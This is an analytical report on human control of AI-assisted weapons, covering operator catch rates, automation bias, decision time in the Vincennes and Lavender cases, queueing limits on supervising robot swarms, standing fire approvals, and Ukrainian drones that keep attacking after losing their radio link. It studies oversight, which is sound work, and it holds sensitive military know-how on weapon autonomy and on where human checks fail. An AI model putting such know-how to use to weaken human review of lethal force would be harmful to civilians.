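In an invented example, software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. With no check, 10 per cent of the attacks would be mistakes. The first and second operators in the table each wrongly reject 45 good targets, but the first catches 30 of the errors and the second catches 90.

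| | Wrong targets rejected | Good targets rejected | Targets approved | Errors among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| 75 rejections at random, on average | 7.5 | 67.5 | 925 | 92.5 (10%) |
| First operator | 30 | 45 | 925 | 70 (7.6%) |
| Second operator | 90 | 45 | 865 | 10 (1.2%) |

A person who rejects 75 targets at random leaves the error rate where it was, although her log contains as many rejections as the first operator's. Commanders therefore cannot show that a check works by pointing out that operators sometimes say no. The general formula shows why. Let *e* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong nominations the operator rejects (her catch rate), and *f* the share of good nominations she rejects. The error rate among the approved targets is then:

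*e*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

If *c* and *f* are equal, the result is *e*, and the check adds nothing. The first operator catches 30 per cent of the machine's mistakes and rejects 5 per cent of good targets, so her check helps, but 70 wrongful attacks still go ahead.

If the software makes fewer mistakes and the operator performs as before, she rejects more good targets for each error she catches. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong. The first operator now catches three errors and rejects about 50 good targets, or more than 16 for each error caught, compared with 1.5 before. A commander who sees that most of the targets she rejects are good may press her to approve more, even though she is as careful as she was.

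In a real operation, nobody may know which of the machine's target nominations were wrong until much later, if ever. One way to test operators is to insert false targets among the nominations and count how many they reject. Airport security managers do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. During an exercise, an army could mix recorded scenes of farmers carrying tools with enough scenes of real fighters to also measure how often operators reject valid targets. In live operations, the weapon would also need a reliable block on firing at these false targets, because an operator who fails the test has approved an attack.

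If an operator catches three of ten seeded errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent. With 30 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 22 to 40 per cent. But adding many false targets makes errors more common, and the luggage experiment suggests that people will then find a larger share of them than they would in normal work. The seeded errors must also resemble the software's real ones, because an operator who rejects an obvious cow may still approve a man with a broom as a target.

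### Whether the remedies help

**Training** has the widest official support. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed an American-led political declaration that asks states to train people who approve the use of military AI, partly to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are encouraging, but Cummings describes the evidence on training as conflicting. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. What the training teaches also matters, since the Patriot crew had been trained to trust the system. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* adds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

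Showing operators how confident an automated aid is has helped them in at least one demanding setting. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 flight instructors fly simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had fewer ice-related stalls and more readily reversed a response that was not working.

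A general statement of reliability is less useful. In the aircraft-recognition task, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, had supposedly undergone extensive testing, while the matched civilians responded almost the same way to tested and untested advisers. The cadets' reaction was sensible, but it could not help them here because the advice was equally likely to be wrong either way. A confidence score can mislead for a similar reason. The Tornado's path met Patriot's criteria, so a score based on the match might well have been high. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

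**Forced justification** requires operators to explain their decisions. Cummings reports an experiment with simulated flights in which people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. The rule has to cover both approvals and rejections, or it will push operators towards whichever needs no explanation. Writing reasons also takes time, which a crew with a minute to decide does not have. When Cummings and Guerlain removed the machine's recommendation, their students also took longer to decide.

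A second approver helps only by catching errors that the first misses. If two operators each catch 30 per cent of errors independently, and either can reject a target, together they catch 51 per cent. They also reject almost twice as many good targets as one operator would. In the example with 1,000 nominations, this leaves 49 errors among about 861 approvals, or 5.7 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent for one operator.

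The 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues also compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to follow wrong instructions and to miss problems that the machine had not reported. Cummings warns that people may also take less responsibility for a task when they share it. The F/A-18 shootdown shows that extra people do not guarantee a better check. A second approver is more likely to help if she decides before hearing the first approver's answer and has another source of information, such as a soldier who can see the back of the house.

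All of these remedies try to improve the operator's performance without changing the machine. Ding (2024) argues that software choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to both the Patriot shootdowns and the *Vincennes* disaster, and that the Army could not have prevented the Patriot failure by improving its own organisation. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and proposes certification before the government awards a contract. The Patriot case supports this argument, because narrower criteria might have kept the system from identifying the Tornado as a missile. But the crew's training and missing communications equipment also contributed, and certifying the design would have addressed neither. Tests with seeded errors would therefore have to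 continue after purchase, using the crews and communications equipment that the army deploys.

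## How much time an operator has, and for how many machines

An operator who catches most of the software's errors in an exercise may catch far fewer in battle if she has ten seconds for each target instead of a minute. Her time for each decision depends on how fast events move, how quickly the equipment sends her a request, and how many other requests are waiting.

### The time one decision takes

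Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, define the time to intervene as the interval between an action becoming observable and becoming irreversible. They write about attacks on computer networks, but the definition also suits physical weapons. When a weapon waits for approval, the operator's time is also limited because the target may leave, or a threat may arrive, before she answers.

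In an invented timing for the robot outside the house, a man appears at the window and stays there for 30 seconds.

| Stage | What happens | Rifle | Mortar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera records enough images for the software to label him | 2 s | 2 s |
| Transmission | The radio link carries the image to the vehicle | 1 s | 1 s |
| Display | The box appears and the operator turns to it | 2 s | 2 s |
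| Understanding | She works out who he is, what he is doing and who is nearby | 10 s | 15 s |
| Deciding | She weighs the attack and answers | 5 s | 5 s |
| Firing | The weapon aims and the projectile arrives | 1 s | 25 s |
| Total | | 21 s | 50 s |

With the rifle, the operator has nine seconds to spare. The mortar shell lands 20 seconds after the man has gone. She cannot call it back, so what she knew when she approved fire has to stay true for another 25 seconds.

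Better electronics would save little time, because sensing, transmission and display take only five of the rifle's 21 seconds. If a commander wants the whole sequence done in ten seconds, most of the saving has to come from understanding and deciding, the stages in which a human check could prevent a mistake.

### Minutes to decide and a wrong identification

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), 7 minutes and 8 seconds passed between radar detection of the airliner and the impact of the cruiser's missile. The captain, William Rogers, learned of a possible threat roughly three minutes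 after detection and decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds later.

The crew made the critical error early. An operator sent an electronic query to find out what kind of aircraft had taken off, but he aimed it at the airport and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered. He reported a possible F-14 fighter, and the crew kept that label, although the airliner sent only a code that civilian aircraft also use. One crew member jumped up and told the captain that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him.

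Rogers had proposed to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but waited until it was about 10 miles away, which gained him roughly a minute and a half. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, he heard that it was descending, although the ship's computer showed it climbing the whole time. He received nothing during the wait that corrected the earlier false report.

The investigators could not fully explain the report of a descent. They suggested that someone had misread a display or that listeners had mistaken the range for the altitude. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, instead writes that Rogers asked about the aircraft by a track number that the computer had since reassigned to an American jet, which was descending. The recorded data are consistent with this, since they show that number attached to a distant aircraft flying at 448 knots.

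Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that the ship's Aegis system could not identify types of aircraft and that people had to make that judgement. Kahn and colleagues' statement that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian therefore needs qualifying. The computer did have the correct altitude and code, and the investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on those data alone. Crowe, however, doubted that the altitude would have been decisive.

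The frigate USS *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft with less advanced radar, and its captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. According to Cox, he concluded that it was an airliner but did not tell the *Vincennes* because he assumed the cruiser had better information. Carlson had an easier task, since the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle. Still, he reached a better answer in about the same time, so lack of time cannot fully explain the cruiser's error.

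Rogers also could not give the aircraft his full attention for those 3 minutes and 40 seconds. One of his guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots so that the other could fire threw books and equipment around the control room. He was responsible for two other American ships as well. US Department of Defense investigators concluded that the surface battle left him very little time to check what his crew told him. Measuring his decision time from the radar log would therefore overestimate how long he had to think.

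### The reported 20-second reviews

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Longreads (2024) reprints a passage in which one source describes normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The source also said that personnel often acted only as a "rubber stamp".

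The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the magazine interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The list reportedly included as many as 37,000 people at one point, and the officers understood the system to be about 90 per cent accurate. Fortune (2024) repeats these figures but says it could not verify the officers' accounts and that the article names none of them.

The Israeli military, the IDF, denied the report in a statement to the Guardian. It said it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people its forces may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm for each target.

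The IDF and the officers agree that a database existed and that analysts used it in finding targets, but they contradict each other on what the software does. They conflict less on how long the reviews took, because the IDF describes what its rules require while the officers describe what they did. The IDF's statement does not mention the 20-second figure, which is one unnamed officer's estimate of his or her own practice, though the other officers also spoke of checks lasting seconds. There is no published log of how long reviewers usually took, how many people on the list the military attacked, or how many it had listed by mistake.

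If the report is accurate, the reviewers faced a different kind of time pressure from the crew of the *Vincennes*. A suspected militant on a list would not become a threat to the reviewer within half a minute, so the hurry would have come from the number of names and from superiors who wanted targets. The London defence institute RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tired analysts as likely reasons for such short checks. Renic and Schwarz, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), go further and argue that, on this description, the purpose of such systems is "target expansion, not refinement".

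Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,170 hours, which 20 reviewers working eight-hour shifts could complete in 39 days. That is slow for an army at war, but the time depends on staffing and priorities, not on a physical limit.

More time would also have helped little if reviewers had checked only whether the target was a man. If the 90 per cent figure means that one listed person in ten was not a militant, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 mistakes, and checking the target's sex would catch only the women among them. To catch the others, reviewers would have had to examine the intelligence behind each listing, which the officers said the army did not require.

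### How many robots one person can supervise

Robotics researchers had studied divided attention long before these reports. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, meaning how long a person can leave it alone before it does its job too poorly. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use the title word for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. If NT is the neglect time and IT the time one interaction takes, fan-out is:

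FO = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs its operator for 20. While it works alone, she can attend to three others for 20 seconds each, so she can run four robots. This assumes that each robot needs her exactly when she finishes with the previous one and that she notices at once.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time, WT:

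FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example also waits 20 seconds for attention, the result falls from 4 to 2.5. In practice she could look after two robots properly, or three if she accepted that they would sometimes wait too long.

A robot waits while the operator deals with another one, or when she has not noticed that it needs her. It also waits while she thinks about the problem and gives a command, time that Cummings and Mitchell count as part of the interaction. Switching between robots adds a further delay, because she has to remember what the robot was doing and where. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this delay separately.

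They tested the model on 12 people, most of them cadets or officers, each supervising four simulated strike aircraft that flew planned routes by themselves. The participants were split into four groups of three, and each group used a version with a different level of automation. Participants dealt with changes to the plan and, in most versions, armed and fired the weapons. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

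On average, participants took 82 seconds to solve a problem once they had turned to an aircraft, and aircraft waited in a queue for 35 seconds. When a participant failed to notice a problem, the average delay was 264 seconds. These failures accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. Adding the delays to the formula reduced the predicted capacity by between 36 and 67 per cent. The smallest reduction was in the veto version, in which operators no longer had to fire each weapon themselves.

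Having the computer highlight busy periods in the schedule and suggest changes backfired, because participants became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected the aircraft. But with only three people in each group, the comparison between versions is weak. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission, so the delays don't show how many seconds an operator would take in combat. There is better support for the finding that people overlook machines that need attention, which a formula based only on neglect and interaction times leaves out.

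*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) suggests another reason why fan-out estimates are often too high. It distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. An operator who underestimates this time checks on each robot too often and has less time for the others. In the study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

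*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* seems to contradict this, because it finds that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as fan-out. But that finding comes from mathematics and simulation, and is about how many robots a well-ordered schedule can accommodate, whereas Perkins and colleagues studied what human operators achieve. Their result is more relevant to weapons, because a schedule does not help an operator who misjudges when a robot needs her.

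### Supervising movement and approving fire

When one operator controls many machines, the machines usually steer themselves. In the simulation studies that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one operator controlled 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending on how much the machines did alone. The OFFSET programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to let a small infantry unit use swarms of 250 or more small aircraft and ground robots.

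Such a number measures how many machines people can direct around a city, not how many attacks they can review. An operator can send 50 drones to search a district with one command because the drones avoid obstacles and each other without her help. If ten of them find possible targets, she has ten separate decisions to make, each about a different person or object in a different place. Better navigation does not shorten any of these decisions, and it may bring her more requests by letting the drones search faster.

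An armed robot therefore has two neglect times, one for driving and one for requests to fire. It may be able to drive for an hour without help and still send its operator a request to fire every few minutes. Anyone who claims that one person can control a swarm should give both figures, along with the average time the operator takes to review a request.

### When requests form a queue

Suppose an operator supervises 100 robots, and each finds a possible target about once every 42 minutes. Together they send her a request every 25 seconds on average. A review takes her 20 seconds on average, so she appears to have five seconds to spare each time. The basic fan-out formula gives her a capacity of about 126 robots.

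In practice the requests arrive unevenly, and some reviews take much longer than others. The simplest standard model of this is the single-server queue, which assumes the following:

- Requests arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate.
- Review times vary randomly around their average, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
- One operator handles one request at a time, in order of arrival.
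- No request expires, and the process has run long enough to settle down.

She finishes reviews at a rate of 1/20 per second, and requests arrive at a rate of 1/25 per second. The average time from request to decision is one divided by the difference between the two rates:

1 ÷ (1/20 − 1/25) = 100 seconds

Of these 100 seconds, the request waits for 80 and she reviews it for 20. On average, four requests are in the system, including the one she is reviewing. The share of requests that take longer than *t* seconds is *e* to the power −*t*/100. With a deadline of 40 seconds, that share is 0.67, so about two thirds of her decisions come too late.

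The operator is busy only 80 per cent of the time, but she cannot use quiet minutes to review requests that have not arrived yet. When several arrive together, she falls behind and takes a long time to catch up. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. If that applied here, her reviews would become slower or less careful, and the model does not include either effect. With more than 125 robots, requests would arrive faster than she could answer them and the queue would keep growing.

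The result depends partly on the assumption about review times. If every review took exactly 20 seconds, the average time to a decision would fall to 60 seconds, and about 55 per cent of decisions would still miss the deadline. Delays would be longer if requests came in clusters, which is likely in a real battle because several robots may come upon the same group of fighters.

An army can reduce the queue in several ways. Those in the table all leave an operator busy 40 per cent of the time, but their effects differ.

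| Arrangement | Average time from request to decision | Decisions later than 40 s |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, a request every 25 s, 20 s reviews | 100 s | 67% |
| Half as many requests | 33 s | 30% |
| A second operator sharing the same queue | 24 s | 19% |
| One operator, 10 s reviews | 17 s | 9% |

Halving the length of reviews appears to work best, and it adds no salary or equipment costs. A commander who measures only delay will therefore tend to press operators to hurry. The table doesn't show how many mistakes they would miss as a result. To find out, the commander would have to measure what share of mistakes operators catch at each speed.

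### What happens to late requests

If an army keeps the same number of robots and the same review time, it has to decide what to do with requests that an operator cannot answer in time.

It can let them wait. Waiting does little harm if the target is a parked launcher and the robot is behind cover. It is more dangerous if the robot is exposed or people are moving around the target, because the scene may have changed by the time the operator sees the image.

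The army can drop any request that arrives while the operator is busy, in which case the robot holds its fire. In the example, she would never see 44 per cent of requests, but she would answer about 48 per cent of all requests within 40 seconds, compared with 33 per cent when every request waits in line. More decisions are timely because she no longer spends time on targets that have already gone. However, the army misses some lawful targets, and it needs another way to protect a robot or soldiers under attack.

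Changing the order of requests can also help. In the scheduling paper's simulations, robots surveying an area covered ground much faster when their requests were reordered than when they were handled as they came. Armies should be careful about applying this to approvals, because if the software put the quickest cases first to get more answers per minute, the doubtful targets that most need a person's attention would wait longest.

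The operator can approve targets in batches. If she looks at ten targets together for a minute, each gets six seconds. If one nomination in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, about 65 per cent of these batches will contain at least one wrong target. If she can only accept or reject a whole batch, she must either refuse most of them or approve attacks she should have stopped. Batch approval could work better for the vehicles of one military convoy, which share surroundings and legal status, than for ten people in ten streets.

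Finally, the army can replace approval with a veto, so that a late answer no longer prevents an attack. If the operator in the example had 40 seconds to object, two thirds of the attacks would happen before she had finished reviewing them, many of them before she had even started. She would be just as overworked, but on the loop instead of in it, and her delays would now endanger the people the robots are targeting.

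### Whether speed rules out individual approval

Some soldiers and researchers conclude that individual approval has no future. The Conversation reports that an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". Hepworth and colleagues think that close human control holds back more capable robots. The military argument is that if one side's machines fire within two seconds and the other's wait 20 for a human, the second side may lose its machines before the human responds.

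The argument is sound for defence against fast missiles. A missile flying at 600 metres per second covers the last six kilometres in ten seconds, less than half the time in the invented rifle example.

The speed argument is much weaker for targets that stay where they are. The officer's remark depends on how many targets the software produces and how many people review them, and an army chooses both. If software nominates targets faster than people can check them, commanders can slow the tempo by leaving some nominations unused. They give up some attacks, perhaps including valuable ones, but faster approval would also have let through more mistakes.

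Commanders can sometimes gain time even when a threat is approaching. According to Cox, the *Vincennes* had left its assigned station before the shootdown and followed the gunboats into Iranian waters. Rogers had only minutes by the time the airliner took off, partly because of where he had taken his ship. The official investigators noted that American naval weapons could often react faster than sensors could evaluate a target. Letting the weapons fire by themselves would not have improved that evaluation.

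Slowing down is harder when the enemy sets the pace. Another reply is to limit how many systems each operator supervises, or what they may attack. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of control: limits on the weapon's targets, area, duration and effects; measures to keep civilians out of the area; and human supervision with the ability to intervene. They propose these mainly to make autonomous weapons more predictable, but the first two would also shorten the operator's queue of requests. A robot that may attack only armoured vehicles sends fewer requests than one that may attack anyone with a rifle. In an area without civilians, each review takes less time because the operator has fewer people to look for.

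These limits reduce the number of soldiers that swarms could free for other work. An army needs more soldiers if it must have one reviewer for every ten armed robots instead of one for every hundred. But one person could still direct the swarm's movement while several others worked through a shared queue of its requests to fire.

The narrowest way to allow for speed is to permit automatic fire only against incoming munitions. Ships' guns and active protection systems already work this way. A missile has nobody aboard, and the defender has an urgent reason to destroy it. Debris or a stray shot can still hurt people nearby, so the defender has to consider what lies below and beyond the missile.

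The system must also distinguish munitions from everything else in the sky, which the Patriot failed to do when it misidentified a Tornado jet as a missile. One remedy would be to allow automatic fire only at objects faster than any crewed aircraft in the area. That would rule out automatic fire at many cruise missiles and attack drones, but a drone flying at 50 metres per second needs two minutes to cover the same six kilometres, so an operator could usually review it individually. If 40 arrived together, one operator taking 20 seconds over each would need more than 13 minutes.

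## Approval given in advance, and lost communications

A captain who sets her ship's gun to automatic approves in advance every shot it fires until someone switches it off, without knowing how many shots there will be or what they will hit. Armed forces have given orders like this for decades. Radio jamming in Ukraine has now given them a reason to extend the practice to drones.

### Standing orders to fire

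Air-defence commanders set a weapons control status, which determines when their crews may fire without asking. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may also fire at aircraft it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly.

The change from tight to free matters most for an aircraft that nobody can identify. Under weapons tight, the crew must not fire at it. Under weapons free, the order permits them to fire, but the law still requires them to do what they can to check that the aircraft is not civilian. Weapons free is therefore safest in airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft have left. Even weapons hold allows a crew to fire in self-defence. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado believed they were defending themselves, so a stricter status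 might not have saved the aircraft.

A human crew under any of these orders still looks at each aircraft and decides whether the order covers it. A ship's gun in automatic mode, the kind of exception a British minister mentioned in 2013, fires without that human check. The American Phalanx gun searches with its own radar and fires at objects that move like an incoming missile. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode when an Iraqi missile approached. On the usual account, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of strips that confuses radar, and the gun fired at the chaff and hit the *Missouri* with several rounds. The *Jarrett*'s crew had approved firing at missiles, but no one had considered that the gun might fire towards the battleship.

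A loitering munition like the Harpy can strike hours after approval, rather than seconds. Lawyers disagree about when its attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile, as a mine does once laid. Others say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. The first reading demands more of the commander at launch, while under the second there may be no human present to carry out the attacker's duties when the attack begins.

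### Five limits on an advance approval

Suppose the man at the upstairs window has stopped shooting and moved out of sight. The robot's operator has to attend to something else, so she gives the robot a standing permission. For the next ten minutes it may fire its rifle at anyone who shoots from that window, up to five rounds, unless soldiers from her unit enter the house. Her order limits the target profile, area, duration and number of shots, and includes a condition that cancels the permission.

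Her target profile is a muzzle flash at the window. A weapon using this profile could detect the flash correctly and still strike a man who fired once and then surrendered. The risk is smaller for objects that are military by nature, such as warships. Boulanin and colleagues note that a bridge may stop being a military objective while the weapon is still searching.

The area limit helps the operator judge who else is likely to be there. She can do this fairly well for one room, but hardly at all for a district. The limit also depends on the weapon measuring its own position correctly. A drone that has lost satellite navigation could drift out of its permitted area and keep searching as if it were still inside.

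A time limit should run from the last moment a person had good information about the scene. If a drone flies for 40 minutes to reach its search area and then searches for ten, the commander's information is 50 minutes old by the end, even though she might call this a ten-minute approval.

Limiting the number of engagements contains the damage if the other limits fail. Software that mistakes one tractor for a tank will probably make the same mistake with the next. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* describes a Ukrainian system that typically uses one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, each carrying up to 25 small bombs. An operator sets the target zone, orders strikes on targets marked in the drone's video, and can abort. The drones then work out when each bomber acts, and keep attacking until they recognise that the target is destroyed. If they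 fail to recognise a wreck, they could in principle drop as many as 50 bombs on it, unless the operator steps in or someone has set a maximum.

Conditions for cancelling permission to fire help only if the robot can detect, or be notified, that they have been met. If friendly soldiers enter the house, either the robot's sensors must recognise them or someone must send it a signal. A more cautious design would end the permission unless the operator renewed it every minute. That protects the soldiers if the radio fails, but it also lets an enemy with a jammer stop the robot from firing.

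Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits built into the weapon are enough in most battles. They conclude that the law seems to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings.

### How an approval ages

An approval is based on what the approver knew when she gave it, and that information becomes less reliable as time passes. Suppose she sees that an area is empty of civilians, and civilians enter it at random, on average once every 30 minutes. The chance that none has entered after *t* minutes is *e* to the power −*t*/30.

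| Minutes since she last saw the area | Chance that no civilian has entered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 30 | 37% |
| 60 | 14% |

If she wanted to be 95 per cent sure that the area was still empty, her approval would last about a minute and a half. The robot's mortar shell flies for 25 seconds, well within that limit, and the chance that nobody enters during the flight is 99 per cent. Each new look at the area restarts the minute and a half.

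An approval becomes outdated sooner when it covers a larger area. If four times the area brings four times as many civilians, the chance that none has arrived falls to 51 per cent after five minutes, the same as for the original area after 20. A commander therefore cannot judge a time limit without knowing the size of the area. Other assumptions can also stop being true. If the target leaves at random, once an hour on average, the chance that it is still in the original area and no civilian has arrived is 78 per cent after five minutes and 22 per cent after 30.

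The model uses a constant arrival rate, but a street may be empty during a curfew and full ten minutes after it ends. It treats arrivals as independent, although families travel together and people run towards an explosion to help the wounded. It also omits civilians who leave, civilians who were there unseen from the start, and fighters who surrender. The result does not show whether an attack is lawful, because a civilian who enters a large area may never come near the target, and the rule on proportionality does not forbid every risk. A commander would have to estimate the arrival rate, perhaps from an hour of drone video, and the rate could change as soon as the shooting started.

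### Targets locked before the link fails

Pilots of Ukraine's small first-person-view (FPV) drones steer by watching live video from the drone's camera. They often lose the video just before impact, because Russian units jam the signal around valuable equipment or the drone drops behind a hill. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the remedy, which Ukrainian forces call last-mile navigation. The pilot flies the drone to the target area, finds a target and locks on to it. Software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it, with or without a radio link.

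There is good evidence that drones with terminal guidance can continue towards a target the pilot has selected after the signal drops. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot from the 58th brigade recalls a strike 20 kilometres away that he says would have been impossible without such guidance. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* reports that the Russians intercepted video from a Ukrainian drone that shows it locking on and continuing after it loses the signal. The Kyiv Independent calls the feature fairly standard on FPV drones and says the pilot selects the object while the video still works.

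It is less certain how much autonomous navigation helps. CSIS reports that it raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not a controlled comparison, and manufacturers have an interest in high numbers. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* mentions that a longer-range drone used by Ukraine has missed when its automatic lock failed to allow for small obstacles.

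With a target lock, the situation has little time to change after approval. CSIS gives an average lock distance of one kilometre in combat. At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, a drone covers that in 40 seconds, and the model above gives a 98 per cent chance that no civilian enters the area in that time. But the drone follows its target. If a truck turns into a crowded market, the drone would follow it into the crowd, whereas an artillery shell would hit the road where the truck had been expected. The pilot cannot call the drone off if he has lost the link.

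A lock also preserves any mistake the pilot made in identifying the target. Reuters describes the target of the 20-kilometre strike as what "appeared to be" a Russian tank. If the pilot had been wrong, the software would still have guided the drone to the wrong vehicle.

### Targets found after the link fails

A drone that searches for its own target after losing contact is different, because no human has seen what it hits. There is much less evidence that such drones are in regular use.

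The best-known claim concerns Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when Ukraine launched drones from trucks at Russian air bases. Ukraine said that some of the drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route using AI, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. If this is accurate, the approval given in advance was narrow, because people had chosen the bases and the route, and military aircraft parked at a military airfield are lawful targets by nature. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, written the same month, was sceptical about drones in general, saying that those with machine vision could home in on a target after losing contact but could not distinguish targets by themselves.

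Accounts conflict over how much the Hornet, the drone in Militarnyi's report, can do without an operator. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says it can "independently select its target" over Russian-held territory. Forces News says its AI can judge whether a vehicle is a viable target, but that the drone also sends images back to an operator. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says a person chooses the target and the software finishes the attack. According to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, he says all systems now in the field keep substantial human involvement, especially in choosing targets.

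These accounts could all be true if the software proposes targets while the link holds and selects them only when the link fails. Published strike videos cannot show whether a person or the software selected the target, because a truck hit by a drone looks the same either way. Anews says more generally that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

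Some press reports don't make clear whether drones choose their own targets or only finish attacks their pilots began. The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), reprinting an article from *Time*, says that Ukrainian drones attack soldiers without humans in the loop when communications fail, which could mean either. Russian military sources have gone further, claiming that Ukrainian drones home in on faces and body heat, but Litnarovych's *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces* reports this as unverified.

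Manufacturers openly want weapons that can complete missions without communications. CSIS describes one company that says its system can already be given a mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone and carry it out without a link to the operator. Another, The Fourth Law, already sells a lock-on module and hopes that pilots will eventually need only to launch a drone and mark a point on a map. The drone would then fly there, drop its bomb and return in radio silence. CSIS found that such full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield.

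An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to guide drones to an area where the drones will then search by themselves. He warns that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres alone, an error on the way could turn it into a threat to civilians or friendly troops.

### What a weapon should do when it loses contact

Engineers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when its link fails. The main designs put the cost in different places.

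| Design | Military cost | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, by landing, crashing or disarming itself | Loses the attack and often the drone; jamming alone defeats it | Low, though an armed drone may come down near civilians |
| Return | Loses the attack but may save the drone; needs navigation that works without a link | Low, if the drone returns safely with its explosives |
| Finish the approved attack | Low once the operator has locked the target; no help if the link fails earlier | Moderate; nobody can cancel, and the scene may change before impact |
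| Continue within limits | Lowest, because the drone can still look for targets | Highest; no human has seen the target, and the approval keeps ageing |

In NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*, a Ukrainian commander describes drones losing their satellite internet on the way to Russian targets, with many falling from the sky. His units lost more than $1 million worth of drones and stopped almost all operations for three days. The cause was a problem with Starshield, a service funded by the Pentagon, not Russian jamming. Washington denied cutting the service on purpose. An army that needs a live link for every strike therefore depends on whoever runs the network as well as on what the enemy does.

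A drone that loses its link can also keep flying without permission to attack. One widely used Ukrainian guidance system has what CSIS calls a cruise control mode, in which the drone holds its height, speed and direction through a jammed zone. If the link returns on the other side, the pilot looks for a target as usual. This avoids much of what would be lost if the drone stopped, but it does not help if the jamming extends all the way to the target.

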